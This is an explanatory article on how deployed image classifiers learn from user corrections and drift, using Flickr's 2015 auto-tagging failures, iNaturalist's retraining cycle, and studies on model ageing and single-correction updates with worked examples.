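# How image classifiers in use learn from user feedback, and how updating can make them worse

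## What does it mean for an image classifier in use to learn from its users?

An image classifier is a computer model that takes a picture and returns one or more labels for it, usually with a score for each. Photo libraries use classifiers to make pictures searchable, nature apps use them to suggest a species, phones use them to recognise their owner's face, and hospitals use them to flag suspicious scans. Many classifiers are retrained after release on new pictures and on user feedback. User feedback is anything users do that ends up as training data, whether they correct a label, confirm it, delete it or leave it alone. Researchers use the term "continual learning" for the wider problem of training a model on data that arrives over time while trying to keep what it learned earlier. These updates often help, but they can also make a classifier worse.

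### Flickr's automatic tags

On 7 May 2015 Flickr, a photo-sharing site that Yahoo then owned, announced that it would start showing users the tags its software had added to their photos. RBA's *Flickr messes up big time* (2015), a post on a British site about search tools, reported that Flickr had already been using such tags, hidden from users, for about a year. In Flickr's *Introducing* (2014), the company's engineers had described using the same kind of network in photo search.

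Many of the tags were useless, especially "indoor" and "outdoor". Others were baffling. *Flickr's 'new' auto tags* (2015), written by a photographer, reports that riot police were labelled "flower" and "plant". A few were much worse. Griffin (2015), in *Flickr’s auto-tagging feature goes awry, accidentally tags black people as apes*, reported that the software had tagged a portrait of a black man "ape" and "animal", and a photo of a gate at Dachau "jungle gym". CNN Money found "ape" and "animal" on a photo of a white woman wearing face paint, and inferred that the software was not taking skin colour into account. One photo is weak evidence for that, because it shows that the software could make this error with a white person, but not whether it did so as often as with black people.

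Flickr told users to delete wrong tags, saying that "our algorithm learns from that mistake and will perform better in the future". This may have been true, but nobody outside the company could check it. Flickr did not explain how a deletion reached the model, how long that took or how many deletions were needed, and RBA passed on reports that deleted tags sometimes came back. *Tag Prediction at Flickr* (Boakye, Farfade and colleagues, 2016), a technical account later published by members of the team, describes training on the titles, tags and descriptions that users had written themselves, but does not mention deleted automatic tags.

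The visible fix was quicker and cruder. By 20 May, "ape" had been removed from the portrait but "animal" remained, according to PetaPixel's *Flickr Fixing ‘Racist’ Auto-Tagging Feature After Black Man Mislabeled ‘Ape’* (2015). Burgett (2015), in *Flickr faces backlash after new system tags concentration camps ‘jungle gyms’*, guessed from outside the company that the word had been removed from the system's dictionary altogether. Privacy International's *Image recognition software fails at automated tagging* also lists the removal of tags from the vocabulary as part of Flickr's response. In an earlier case, a parent tested the system with a studio photo of their ten-year-old daughter and complained on Flickr's feedback forum about hidden, inappropriate tags. By December 2014, Flickr had replied that it had removed "bikini" and "swimsuit" from the automatic tags.

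Removing a word teaches the model nothing. The network computes what it computed before, and the software stops displaying one of the answers, so a photo of a real ape loses its tag as well. (Both "ape" and "bikini" are among the 4,562 tags that Boakye and colleagues list, though nothing shows that the live site used that list.)

Flickr later also removed the small cross that let users delete an automatic tag, according to RBA's *Flickr no longer allows easy deletion of automatic tags*. The post is undated, but on the site it falls between a photo from March 2016 and the news of Flickr's sale in 2018. Users could still remove a tag by typing the same word in by hand and then deleting that. RBA later added a note that Flickr had restored the option.

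### How a classifier turns a picture into labels

Computers represent a photo as a long list of numbers, one or more for each pixel. A neural network passes this list through a series of layers, each of which calculates a new list from the one before. In a rough description by Flickr's engineers, a network trained on millions of images detects short lines and corners in its first layers, then simple shapes, later eyes and beaks, and eventually heads and wings. Near the end, the network produces a fairly short list of numbers, called the embedding, that represents the whole picture. Embeddings are useful because pictures with similar content tend to have embeddings that lie close together, as Flickr explained when it introduced a search for similar photos.

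The last stage turns the embedding into class scores. In Flickr's 2014 system more than 1,000 separate yes/no classifiers each took the embedding and answered for one kind of thing, such as "bird". Boakye and colleagues give a formula for turning a raw score into a probability:

$$p(c_i \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-s_i(x)-b_i)}$$

Here *x* is the picture, *s<sub>i</sub>* is the network's raw score for tag *i*, and *b<sub>i</sub>* is a correction that the team set by hand for each tag. With a raw score of 2, the probability is 0.88 if the correction is 0 and 0.5 if it is −2, even though the network is the same. To set the corrections, the team ran the classifiers on 100,000 random photos, looked at pictures scoring around 0.9 for a tag, and adjusted *b<sub>i</sub>* until nine out of ten were right. They called the process "cumbersome and error-prone" but considered it critical.

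The network's own numbers, its weights, come from training. A training example is a picture with a label, which is the answer that the trainers treat as correct. In one training step the network scores a small batch of pictures, a formula called the loss measures how far the scores are from the labels, and the training program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

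The learning rate *η* scales the shift. For a yes/no classifier with the usual logarithmic loss, the gradient with respect to the raw score is *p* − *y*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the tag, and *y* is 1 if the tag belongs and 0 if it does not. If the model gives "ape" a probability of 0.9 on a portrait and the label is 0, the gradient is 0.9 and the step lowers the score. If the probability were 0.1, the gradient would be nine times smaller. Boakye and colleagues normally used batches of 256 pictures, and went through the whole training set 90 times when they compared network designs.

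An image classifier uses the same weights for every picture, so an update that lowers the "ape" score for one portrait also changes the scores for other pictures. A network trained only on new data can abruptly get worse at tasks it had already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

### What a click is worth as a label

User feedback has to be turned into a label before the classifier can train on it, and some kinds of feedback contain much more information than others.

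A replacement label is the most informative kind of feedback. If a user changes "dog" to "cat" in a system that allows one label per picture, the change gives the model the right answer and rules out every other. A deletion rules out only one answer. If a user removes "dog" from a picture of a cat, thousands of other tags remain possible, and the model still doesn't have the correct one.

A deletion can also mean that a tag was correct but unwanted. *Flickr's 'new' auto tags* raises this problem with the example of deleting "outdoor" from a photo taken outdoors, which leaves unclear how the algorithm would improve. A training program can't distinguish this from the deletion of a wrong tag. Users may also keep a wrong tag because they like it. When Flickr put many tags on a picture of star anise, the blogger at RBA deleted "foliage" and "forest" but kept "minimalism" as a rather likeable tag,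 while remarking that the spice is far from minimalist. And during the months without the little cross for deleting tags, a user who wanted to remove "dog" had to add "dog" first.

Even a user's confirmation may be mere politeness. On iNaturalist, where people post photos of plants and animals and identify one another's finds, an "Agree" button lets a user back somebody else's identification. In *When should I agree with someone else's identification?*, iNaturalist asks people not to press it to acknowledge or thank someone, and warns that careless agreement can push a wrong identification up to "Research Grade", the site's label for observations whose identification the community has settled. According to iNaturalist's *Less agreeable observations, more agreeable text formatting*, the staff also started showing the button less often, partly in the hope of reducing "thank you" identifications.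 They had probably seen users do this, though neither page gives a count.

By far the most common response is to do nothing. An untouched tag may be right, it may be wrong but tolerable, or the owner may never have looked at it. The last seems most likely for big collections: the photographer behind *Flickr's 'new' auto tags* had more than 2,600 photos, and at first users had to delete tags one at a time. A missing tag is just as ambiguous. Boakye and colleagues found that missing labels were the most common fault in user-written tags. Their training pictures had about 1.07 tags each, while an ordinary snapshot shows several things, so treating every absent tag as a "no" would have added many false negatives to the training data.

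User labels still have value. On 67 kinds of object in COCO, a public set of hand-labelled photos, the Flickr team's network scored 0.459 after training only on users' noisy annotations, and 0.461 when it had first trained on ImageNet, a large curated collection. (The measure, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the right pictures rank nearer the top.) Further training on COCO's modest set of clean labels raised the first score to 0.637.

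An operator can also count tags that users leave unchanged as correct. These tags become pseudo-labels, which are labels that a model produced and that are treated as true in training. This creates a feedback loop, in which the model's outputs shape the data it is next trained on.

### Three ways to update

*OCRR* (2026), which proposes a way to measure how well classifiers recover after corrections, describes three possible responses to a mistake: ignore it, queue the correction for the next retraining, or update the model at once.

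Queueing leads to periodic retraining, where the operator builds a new version from stored data at intervals and replaces the old one. iNaturalist works like this. When a user corrects an identification, the correction stays in the database until the staff export a copy of the data. They train a new version on that copy, test it on observations they kept out of training, and publish it. They exported the data for version 2.27 on 16 November 2025 and released it 52 days later, on 7 January 2026, according to the release notes, *Updated computer vision model and geomodel with over 1,000 new taxa* (2026). A correction made on 17 November therefore could not affect suggestions until a later version. A species also needs roughly 100 photos and 60 observations to be included in the model, so the first few people to identify a rare beetle may wait much longer for their identifications to have an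 effect.

Phones can lag further behind. In July 2026 iNaturalist (2026) moved the live suggestions in its new app from version 2.20 straight to 2.30.

Retraining does not have to start from scratch each time. iNaturalist's *A new computer vision model (v2.1) including 1,770 new taxa* describes a source model that trained for about four months on 27 million photos. The staff then derived a new version from it every month by transfer learning, which reuses what the source model had already learned.

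An online update changes the model after each example or small batch, while people are using it, so the model can learn quickly. *OCRR* argues that a 95% accurate model that cannot learn from corrections is worse in deployment than a 90% accurate model that can. The first model makes 50 errors per thousand pictures and the second makes 100, so the second becomes more accurate only after corrections have cut its total errors by more than half, counting any new errors they cause. Online updating also leaves little time to test a change before it reaches users.

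A classifier can also learn by updating a stored memory while its network stays fixed. *Continual Error Correction on Low-Resource Devices* (2025) describes a system in which a small network on the user's device turns each picture into an embedding and compares it with stored prototypes, which are embeddings that stand for a class. The picture gets the label of the nearest prototype. When a user corrects a mistake, the device adds that picture's embedding to the memory under the right label, and similar pictures may match it from then on. The network's weights don't change, and deleting the entry undoes the correction. However, the network's embeddings never improve, so if it gives two species nearly identical ones, extra prototypes will do little to separate them.

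### When the world changes, and when only the model does

People use the word "drift" for two different problems. One is data drift, which is a change in the pictures (*x*) the model receives, in how common each correct label (*y*) is, or in which label is correct for a given picture.

*Drift in the images*, also called covariate shift, changes *p*(*x*), the mix of pictures, while the right label for any given picture stays the same. For example, when a wildlife camera switches from daylight to infrared, badgers that used to look brown look grey, but the right label is still "badger".

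*Drift in class frequencies*, or label shift, changes *p*(*y*) while the pictures in each class look the same as before. Suppose a classifier correctly tags 90% of snow pictures as "snow" and wrongly gives that tag to 1% of the rest, perhaps to dusty building sites (Flickr made this mistake with one of RBA's photos). With these rates unchanged, about 31% of its "snow" tags are right in autumn, when one photo in 200 shows snow, and about 96% are right after heavy snowfall, when one in five does.

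*Drift in the right label*, or concept drift, is a change in *p*(*y* | *x*), meaning that the correct label for the same picture changes. In 2016 American ornithologists split the western scrub-jay into two species, California and Woodhouse's scrub-jay, so every photo labeled with the old name needed a new label. iNaturalist sometimes drops taxa from its model because of changes like this.

Degradation through updating is a loss of quality that the updates themselves cause, and it can happen without data drift. Suppose an album has 100 photos, 90 of dogs and 10 of foxes. Version 1 of the classifier labels 88 dogs and 8 foxes correctly, for a total of 96. The owner corrects the two reddish dogs that it labelled as foxes, and the app trains only on those two corrections. Version 2 labels all 90 dogs correctly, but it now answers "dog" so often that it gets only 2 of those 8 foxes right, and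 its total falls to 92. The photos and their correct labels haven't changed, and both corrections were accurate. The six lost foxes are negative flips, which are images that the old version classified correctly and the new version gets wrong.

A model update may have caused the error that a user reported in the iNaturalist forum thread *iNaturalist bird recognition regressed in the last month or so*. The site had correctly identified a short-toed snake eagle in a very bad old photo, but a couple of months later it suggested the wrong species. The photo was the same, so drift in the images cannot explain the change. The user suspected a change in how the system handles location, and another participant attributed the error to bad luck in the training samples. Even if the new model caused the error, one such mistake does not show that the classifier became worse overall. In 2024, iNaturalist's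 *New Computer Vision Model (v2.16) with over 1,000 new species!* reported average accuracy of 90.7% for the new version and 90.6% for the old. Averages that close are compatible with many photos changing from right to wrong and many others from wrong to right.

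## Does a classifier that is never updated get worse?

A classifier whose weights never change always gives the same photo the same scores. It can still lose accuracy, but only through data drift, as the world changes. The case for updating it therefore depends on how fast the pictures it receives change and how much that reduces its accuracy.

### The 91% figure

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested 128 combinations of a model and a dataset and found that 91% lost quality as the model aged. The experiment was too narrow to support a forecast for every AI system that is never updated.

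The team combined four standard kinds of model (a linear regression, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network) with 32 datasets, none of which contained images. Two datasets covered the weather in Basel, four covered delays at hospital outpatient facilities, 15 covered flight delays at US airports and 11 covered share prices. Every model predicted a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, instead of choosing a label.

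For each combination the researchers simulated 20,000 deployments. Each time they picked a random date, trained the model on the year before it, and tested the model on data from a random number of days later. They then compared the later error with the error at the time of training:

$$E_{rel}(dT)=\frac{MSE(t_0+dT)}{MSE(t_0)}$$

MSE is the average squared difference between the prediction and the true value, *t<sub>0</sub>* is the training date and *dT* is the model's age. A ratio of 2 means that the squared error doubled, so the typical error is about 41% larger. The paper does not state how far the ratio had to rise for a combination to count towards the 91%.

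In the experiment by Vela and colleagues, some models' accuracy barely changed over several years, while others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly. On one dataset, the neural network began to lose accuracy after about a year, but the linear regression stayed accurate. They had deliberately chosen datasets without sudden changes, and they concluded that ageing is a distinct phenomenon that data drift can trigger but cannot fully explain. This can't be literally true, because a fixed model's expected error would not depend on its age if the new data had the same statistical make-up as the training data. The experiment does show that visible drift is a poor predictor of how much accuracy a model loses, since the same change in the data can make one model much less accurate without affecting another.

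The 91% is not the share of image classifiers that will fail. Share prices may move outside the range they covered in the training year, and a random forest cannot predict a price higher than any it was trained on. Classifying dogs is easier, since dogs look much as they did ten years ago. The 128 results also overlap heavily, because 26 of the 32 datasets came from airports and shares. In *High Time for Pathology AI*, Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) call degradation a potential risk, not an inevitable one, and warn against reading the 91% as an estimate for pathology tools.

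### Photographs in date order

Better evidence comes from training a model on the early years of a collection of dated pictures and testing it on the later ones. In *WILDS* (2020), models trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 did worse on later years, and worst on 2017. *Wild-Time* (2022) reported a small drop in accuracy for satellite images, from 58.1% to 54.1%, but a large one for American yearbook portraits, from 98.0% to 79.5%.

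In *The CLEAR Benchmark*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2022) sorted Flickr photos from 2004 to 2014 into periods and labelled ten subjects, including cameras, computers and cosplay, chosen because they had changed over the decade. A model trained on the first labelled period scored 90% on photos from that period and 82% on photos from the last. A classifier of subjects that change less, such as trees or beaches, would probably have lost less accuracy.

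CLOC, another collection of Flickr photos, provides little evidence about how a classifier's accuracy changes if it is never updated. It contains 39 million photos from 2007 to 2014, sorted into 712 places, according to *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (2023), and the task is to say where each photo was taken. Ordinary training gives an accuracy of only 10 to 20% on held-out photos, and *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) notes that recent work mostly scores models that keep learning as the photos arrive, rather than models that are never updated.

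Many classifiers now start from a large pretrained model, and an early test of one was reassuring. *TiC-CLIP* (Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions from web data up to 2020. On web pictures from 2021 and 2022, CLIP was about 8% worse than newer models at this matching, and the gap was wider for captions that mentioned COVID-19. The gap in classifying everyday objects was only about 1% on average, though it reached about 4% for motor vehicles. On Flickr data there was no such gap.

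In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) also used the yearbooks, with 37,921 portraits from 1905 to 2013, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. They trained 21 models to tell male from female students. Nine of the models were pretrained encoders (networks that turn a picture into an embedding), including CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv3. They froze these encoders and trained only a small final layer. For each year, they trained every model on all portraits up to that year and tested it on the years that followed.

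On average, the frozen encoders scored 7.9 to 10.4 percentage points lower on later years, while convolutional networks trained from scratch scored 12.3 to 13.9 points lower. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that pretrained encoders degrade less over time, but these results are only weak support because the encoders started with such low scores that they had little room to fall. DINOv3 averaged about 66% at the training date and 58% afterwards, on a task where guessing gives 50%. The best convolutional network still scored 79% on later years, well above every frozen encoder.

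The results also varied widely with the year training stopped, which the averages don't show. With a cutoff of 1944, the frozen encoders lost more than the convolutional networks (21.4 points against 16.7). With a cutoff of 1978, both groups did better on later portraits than on those from 1978, by 4.4 and 5.3 points. Nobody had updated the models, so the later portraits must have been easier for them.

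Pictures can also become harder, and then accuracy falls even for a model trained on the latest data. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, therefore compare the old model with one trained on the year in question:

$$g(t,\tau)=\frac{A(t,\tau)}{A(\tau,\tau)}$$

Here *A*(*t*, *τ*) is the accuracy that a model trained in year *t* gets on pictures from year *τ*. Suppose a classifier scored 80% when it was new and scores 54% today. If a newly trained model would score only 60% on today's pictures, the ratio is 54/60, or 0.9, and retraining would recover 6 of the 26 lost points.

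On satellite images, models that Iovine and colleagues stopped updating kept at least 0.6 times the score of a new model for about five years on average. That threshold is lenient, since a model scoring 36% would pass if a new one could reach 60%. But the test covered only six years ahead, so some of the models might have lasted longer.

### A model can be wrong for a place from the start

The study closest to everyday use, *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026), used pictures from 546 fixed wildlife cameras, with pictures spanning at least six months from each. It tested BioCLIP 2, a pretrained model that can recognise more than 800,000 species, and gave it a list of the species expected at each site. Without any local training, the model scored above 90% at 161 sites but only 50 to 80% at 162 others.

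At many sites the classifier already scored poorly in the first months, so ageing cannot be the main explanation; the model had never suited those sites. An operator may blame a classifier's poor results on its age when the real problem is that nobody tested it on local pictures before launch.

### Slow change and sudden change

Fashions and product designs change slowly. In CLEAR, accuracy fell eight points over most of a decade, which gives an operator plenty of time to notice. A new species causes errors immediately, because a classifier with a fixed list of answers gets every photo of a species missing from that list wrong. These errors may hardly affect average accuracy, since few people photograph the new species, but they matter a great deal to those who do. BioCLIP 2 partly avoids the problem by comparing each picture with embeddings of species names, so an operator can add a name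 without retraining, though the model may still not recognise the animal.

A new camera, scanner or software version can change every picture at once. Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning*, studied such a change in breast ultrasound. They used shear wave elastography, which measures how fast waves travel through a lump, an indication of how stiff it is. They trained four kinds of model to recognise malignant lumps on data from 1,288 patients at several centres, all measured with the original software. They then tested the models on 385 patients from a single centre, where a physician had measured each lump with both versions of the software.

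The update raised the average of the first reading in the test group from 2.95 to 4.80 metres per second, although the lumps were the same. The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a model scores a random malignant lump higher than a random benign one.

| Model | Original software | Updated software |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.902 | 0.941 |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 0.872 | 0.934 |
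| MARS (a more flexible regression) | 0.894 | 0.847 |

Two of the models improved without retraining, probably because the new software separates malignant from benign lumps more clearly. MARS got worse, though the evidence for that is weaker than for the improvements (*p* = 0.045, against *p* < 0.001 for each). The fourth model, a support vector machine, failed a check of whether its probabilities matched how often lumps were malignant.

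The study is only a partial guide to image classifiers. The most important inputs were the patient's age and a stiffness reading rather than the pixels of a scan, and all the machines came from one manufacturer. New software might affect a network that works on the raw image quite differently. Measuring the same patients twice is still a strong design because it rules out a change in the patients as the cause.

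### Why retraining is not always the remedy

Jeon and colleagues also tested whether retraining would help. At 20 of their camera sites, they retrained BioCLIP 2 on all the labelled pictures collected so far and tested it on pictures from the next period, usually about a month. Average accuracy was 75.8% for the original model and 53.2% for the retrained one. At one site, retraining lowered accuracy from 97.7% to 73.6%.

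A few species dominated the training pictures, with the two most common at a site making up about 71% of its images on average across the benchmark. An animal absent in one month might also turn up in the next. But even when the researchers trained on pictures from every period at a site, including those they would test on, ordinary retraining did worse than no retraining at 214 of the 546 sites, so change over time was not the only problem.

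A more careful method raised average accuracy at the 20 sites to 82.2%. It trained only a small set of added weights and adjusted the loss for how common each species was. Accuracy rose by 5.6 to 26.8 points at the eight sites where the original model was weakest, but fell at four of the six sites where that model was strongest.

Stopping early can be a mistake too. At eight long-running cameras, the carefully retrained model scored 73.1% on later pictures if the researchers froze it after a quarter of the periods, which was below the 76.2% of the model with no local training. Freezing it after three quarters gave 82.7%. (Each stopping point leaves different pictures for the test, so the comparison is rough.)

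Operators also have to decide which old pictures to keep. Retraining on all of them assumes that the future will resemble the whole of the past, as Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues (2026) note in *To Retain or to Adapt?*. They compare a model trained on all the data so far with one that starts afresh whenever conditions change, using the same amount of computation for each. Old data help at first, but if they conflict with current conditions, they also leave a lasting error. That error outweighs the early benefit if current conditions persist for long enough. In tests with controlled drift, a model trained on a limited window of recent data outperformed both. Lin and colleagues found a smaller benefit with Flickr photos, where favouring recent pictures raised accuracy by about one percentage point when storage was limited.

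Sometimes a classifier gets worse because of a problem outside the model. If a new scanner makes every image darker, correcting the brightness may be easier and safer than changing the network. Yousef and colleagues recommend finding the cause of a decline first and treating retraining as one option among several. Retraining needs recent pictures with correct labels, and Vela and colleagues warn that it carries risks, including catastrophic forgetting.

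### When to leave a model alone

Leaving a classifier alone is reasonable if it does well on recent pictures from the place where people use it, and if the equipment and the list of classes have stayed the same. A high score on a public benchmark is not enough, since BioCLIP 2's results varied across the camera sites. The operator should also have some evidence that a retrained version would do little better. The operator can test this directly by training a new version and comparing the two on new pictures, without having to release it.

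Waiting to retrain makes more sense when good labels are scarce, especially for rare classes, because retraining did the most harm at the camera sites under those conditions. The decision also depends on how serious the mistakes are. A few outdated labels for cameras do little harm in a photo library, but a hospital cannot accept a similar rise in missed tumours, even if average accuracy still looks good.

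Even then, someone has to keep testing the model. Jeon and colleagues tried simple ways of predicting, from one period's unlabelled pictures, whether an update would help in the next, and these did about as well as guessing. After a change of scanner or imaging software, an earlier test no longer justifies leaving the model alone. The ultrasound update helped two models and apparently harmed a third, and the only way to find out which models it had helped was to test them on the new readings.

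## How does one correction change the model?

Each retraining at the wildlife cameras used every labelled picture from the site so far, but a user who corrects a label supplies just one. Suppose an app labels a photo of a white Arctic fox "dog", and the user changes the label to "fox". The app could store the photo's embedding as another example of a fox, adjust the network's weights a little, or save the photo for the next full retraining. Storing the embedding takes a fraction of a millisecond and is easy to undo. Adjusting the weights takes longer, can change the scores of any other picture, and is hard to reverse. Full retraining is the slowest, and the retrained model may still mislabel the fox.

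### Storing the corrected photo

In the prototype memory of *Continual Error Correction on Low-Resource Devices*, built by researchers at Samsung and the Greek research centre CERTH, the software compares a new picture's embedding *z* with each stored prototype *p* by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(z,p)=\frac{z\cdot p}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which we get by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Dividing it by the lists' lengths as vectors gives a measure of the angle between them. This measure is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

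Before release, the team fine-tuned DINOv2, a large pretrained network, on food photos on a server, then trained a much smaller network to reproduce its embeddings. They grouped each dish's training embeddings into three clusters and stored the centres as the dish's first three prototypes. Each correction on the phone adds another prototype for the right dish. When the memory is full, the system drops a prototype, for example the least recently used one, but the paper reports no test of this rule.

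On Food-101, a collection of photos of 101 dishes, the system was initially 90.6% accurate. After one labelled photo per dish, it corrected 51.1% of its earlier errors and got 0.018% of its earlier correct answers wrong. Per 10,000 photos, that is about 480 errors fixed and two new ones. With 50 labelled photos per dish, those figures rose to about 906 and 79. The results for 102 kinds of flower were similar.

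These repair rates may be too high. The paper describes users correcting photos from the misclassified set, but does not say whether the team excluded those photos when scoring that set. Food-101 has 1,000 photos of each dish, and the team tested on 15% of them, or 150 per dish, of which the model misclassified about 14. Counting the corrected photos as repaired would add at most about 7 points to the 51.1% rate for one correction per dish, but could account for most of the 91.0% rate for ten.

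How well a correction works also depends heavily on the embedding. When the team trained the small network on food photos without the large one's help, one photo per dish fixed only 0.6% of the errors. The fine-tuned large network had the best starting accuracy, 92.4%, but one photo per dish fixed just 15.1% of its errors. An operator who chose on accuracy alone would have picked the fine-tuned large network, which users could hardly correct.

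### Averaging the photo in, or keeping it separate

Many systems store a single average for each class instead of several prototypes. Motetti, Dugas du Villard and colleagues (2026), in *MAUPITI*, give the usual update:

$$N \leftarrow N+1,\qquad m \leftarrow m+\frac{1}{N}(z-m)$$

Here *m* is the class average and *N* is the number of embeddings in it. Suppose the "fox" average comes from nine photos of red foxes and lies at (1, 0), and the new photo, of an Arctic fox, lies at (0, 1). After the correction *N* is 10, so the average moves a tenth of the way towards the new photo, to (0.9, 0.1).

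That change may be too small to fix the app's answer even for the corrected photo. If the "dog" average lies at (0.6, 0.8), the Arctic fox photo has a similarity of 0.8 to "dog" and only 0.11 to the updated "fox" average, so the app still answers "dog". If the app stored the photo's embedding separately, the photo would have a similarity of 1 to it, and the app would answer "fox" straight away.

Repeating the correction eventually fixes the Arctic fox but makes the model misclassify red foxes. After 13 corrections at (0, 1), the Arctic fox is closer to the "fox" average than to the "dog" average. But the "fox" average has moved so far that red foxes at (1, 0) are now closer to "dog" (similarity 0.60) than to "fox" (0.57). This happens because one average cannot represent two groups of foxes with the dogs in between.

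If the Arctic fox is stored as a separate prototype, the model also labels as "fox" any other picture that is most similar to that prototype, which may include some white dogs. Averaging instead slightly shifts the boundary between "fox" and neighbouring classes. Neither method changes a picture's similarity to the other classes, such as "dog" or "cat".

If a system stores each correction as a separate entry, deleting that entry undoes the correction. *Revisiting a kNN-based Image Classification System with High-capacity Storage* (2022) describes removing wrong labels this way. If the system instead averages the correction's embedding with others, undoing the correction means subtracting that embedding, which is possible only if the system has kept a copy of it.

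Motetti and colleagues' system recognises poses, such as a raised right arm, on a 16-by-16-pixel heat sensor. It has only 16 kilobytes of data memory, so it does not keep old examples. Updating an average adds less than 0.12 milliseconds to the roughly 50 that the sensor takes to classify a picture. To avoid division, the chip updates an average only when the number of examples reaches a power of two, so a ninth example has no effect until the sixteenth arrives.

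When Motetti and colleagues taught a model a fifth pose from four examples, its average accuracy across all five poses was 88%, compared with 94% when all five were in the original training. With two new poses, accuracy fell to 68%. The averaging method still did better than retraining the last layer or the whole network on the new examples alone.

A memory of separate embeddings can also work on a much larger scale. In *Towards flexible perception with visual memory*, Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues (2024) stored embeddings of all 1.28 million ImageNet training pictures and classified each new picture by a vote among the nearest ones. Adding 64 new classes changed accuracy on the original 1,000 by no more than 0.04 percentage points, and the system classified about 87% of pictures from the new classes correctly. The memory was 83.6% accurate, compared with 86.3% for a last layer trained on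 the same embeddings.

Voting can also cancel a single correction. In Geirhos and colleagues' best simple scheme, votes are weighted by rank, but the second- and third-nearest pictures together still outweigh the nearest. If the stored Arctic fox is the nearest match and the next two are dogs, those two outvote it, and more distant neighbours may well be dogs too.

Storing every correction makes the memory grow, but search doesn't have to become slow. *Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint* (2023) keeps all its data, updates after every example, and finds the nearest entries with an approximate search.

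### When the picture belongs to no known class

A new species or product has no prototype, so the system first has to notice that a picture fits none of its classes. Kaymak, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning After Model Deployment*, do this with the Mahalanobis distance:

$$d(z,\mu)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

Here *μ* is a class average, and the matrix *Σ* records how widely embeddings usually spread around their class average in each direction. A gap of 1 counts as 2 where the typical spread is 0.5, and as 0.5 where the spread is 2. If the picture is too far from every class, the system asks a person for its label. It then starts an average for a new class or updates an existing class's average with the running formula above. All classes share the same *Σ*, which never changes, so a new class needs only an average. When the team gave each new class its own matrix, accuracy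 on one dataset fell from 85.3% to 82.9%, probably because 50 pictures are too few to estimate a matrix.

This method would probably not help with the Arctic fox. The system prompts the user for a label only when it flags a picture as unfamiliar, and it may not flag a fox that looks like a dog. Even if the user did label the picture "fox", the system would discard the answer, because it updates only classes it has discovered since release.

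Kaymak and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, three standard sets of small pictures of animals and objects. The system first learned half the classes in each set, then received a mixed stream with 50 pictures from every class. A program took the place of users and looked up the answers in the dataset.

| Dataset | Accuracy after the stream | Network fine-tuned on all classes together |
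|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.7% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.3% | 89.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 81.7% | 85.9% |

The fine-tuned network did worse on CIFAR-10, probably because it had 4,500 pictures of each old class and only 50 of each new one. The system was less reliable at detecting unfamiliar pictures than at classifying. Its F-score for detection, which combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of unfamiliar pictures it caught, was between 76% and 81%. Users also have to answer many questions, because the system keeps asking about pictures of a new class until it has updated that class's average 30 times. Accuracy on the old classes fell slightly as new ones were added. The old classes' averages had not changed, but each picture now had more possible wrong answers.

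### Taking a gradient step

A gradient step changes the network itself. For the corrected photo *x*, the training rule from earlier splits into two derivatives:

$$w^{+}=w-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f}\,\frac{\partial f(x,w)}{\partial w}$$

The first derivative shows how far the score *f* is from what the label requires, and the second shows how much each weight affects that score. He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, work out what a small step does to the score of a different picture *x′*:

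$$f(x',w^{+})-f(x',w)\approx-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f}\left\langle\frac{\partial f(x',w)}{\partial w},\frac{\partial f(x,w)}{\partial w}\right\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote a dot product, which is large if the same weights strongly affect both scores in the same direction. It is zero only if no weight affects both scores or the effects cancel out.

The arithmetic is easiest if the app trains only the last layer. The "fox" score is then the dot product of the embedding with the class's weights, plus a constant called the bias. For two embeddings *z* and *z′*, the term in angle brackets becomes *z*·*z′* + 1, where the 1 comes from the bias. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the model gives the Arctic fox photo a "fox" probability of 0.1, so the error is −0.9. One step raises the photo's "fox" score by 0.18, that of a typical dog at (0.6, 0.8) by 0.162, and that of a red fox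 at (1, 0) by 0.09. A real embedding has hundreds of numbers, so a teapot's embedding could also be at right angles to the Arctic fox's. The teapot's "fox" score would then rise by 0.09 too, because every picture shares the bias.

One step like this would change few labels, and it wouldn't correct the label on the Arctic fox photo. At this learning rate, the photo's "fox" probability takes 16 steps to pass 0.5. By then, the "fox" probability of a typical dog photo that also started at 0.1 has reached about 0.46.

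Some small devices save memory by updating only the biases, according to *What changes after deployment?* (2026), a survey of learning on such devices. If the app updated only the last layer's bias for "fox", every picture's "fox" score would rise by the same amount.

In deeper networks the effect is usually more local. He and Su trained networks on artificial shapes and measured how much a training step on one point changed the prediction for another. In ordinary networks the change shrank steadily with distance, with correlations of −0.97 and −0.92. In linear networks, which lack the usual non-linear steps between layers, the correlations were weaker, at −0.48 and −0.14. But a network may treat two photographs as similar even if they look unrelated to a person. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) interprets the dot product as the model's measure of similarity. If the network relies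 on snow to recognise Arctic foxes, correcting it on a photo of an Arctic fox could change its prediction for a snowy road more than for a red fox.

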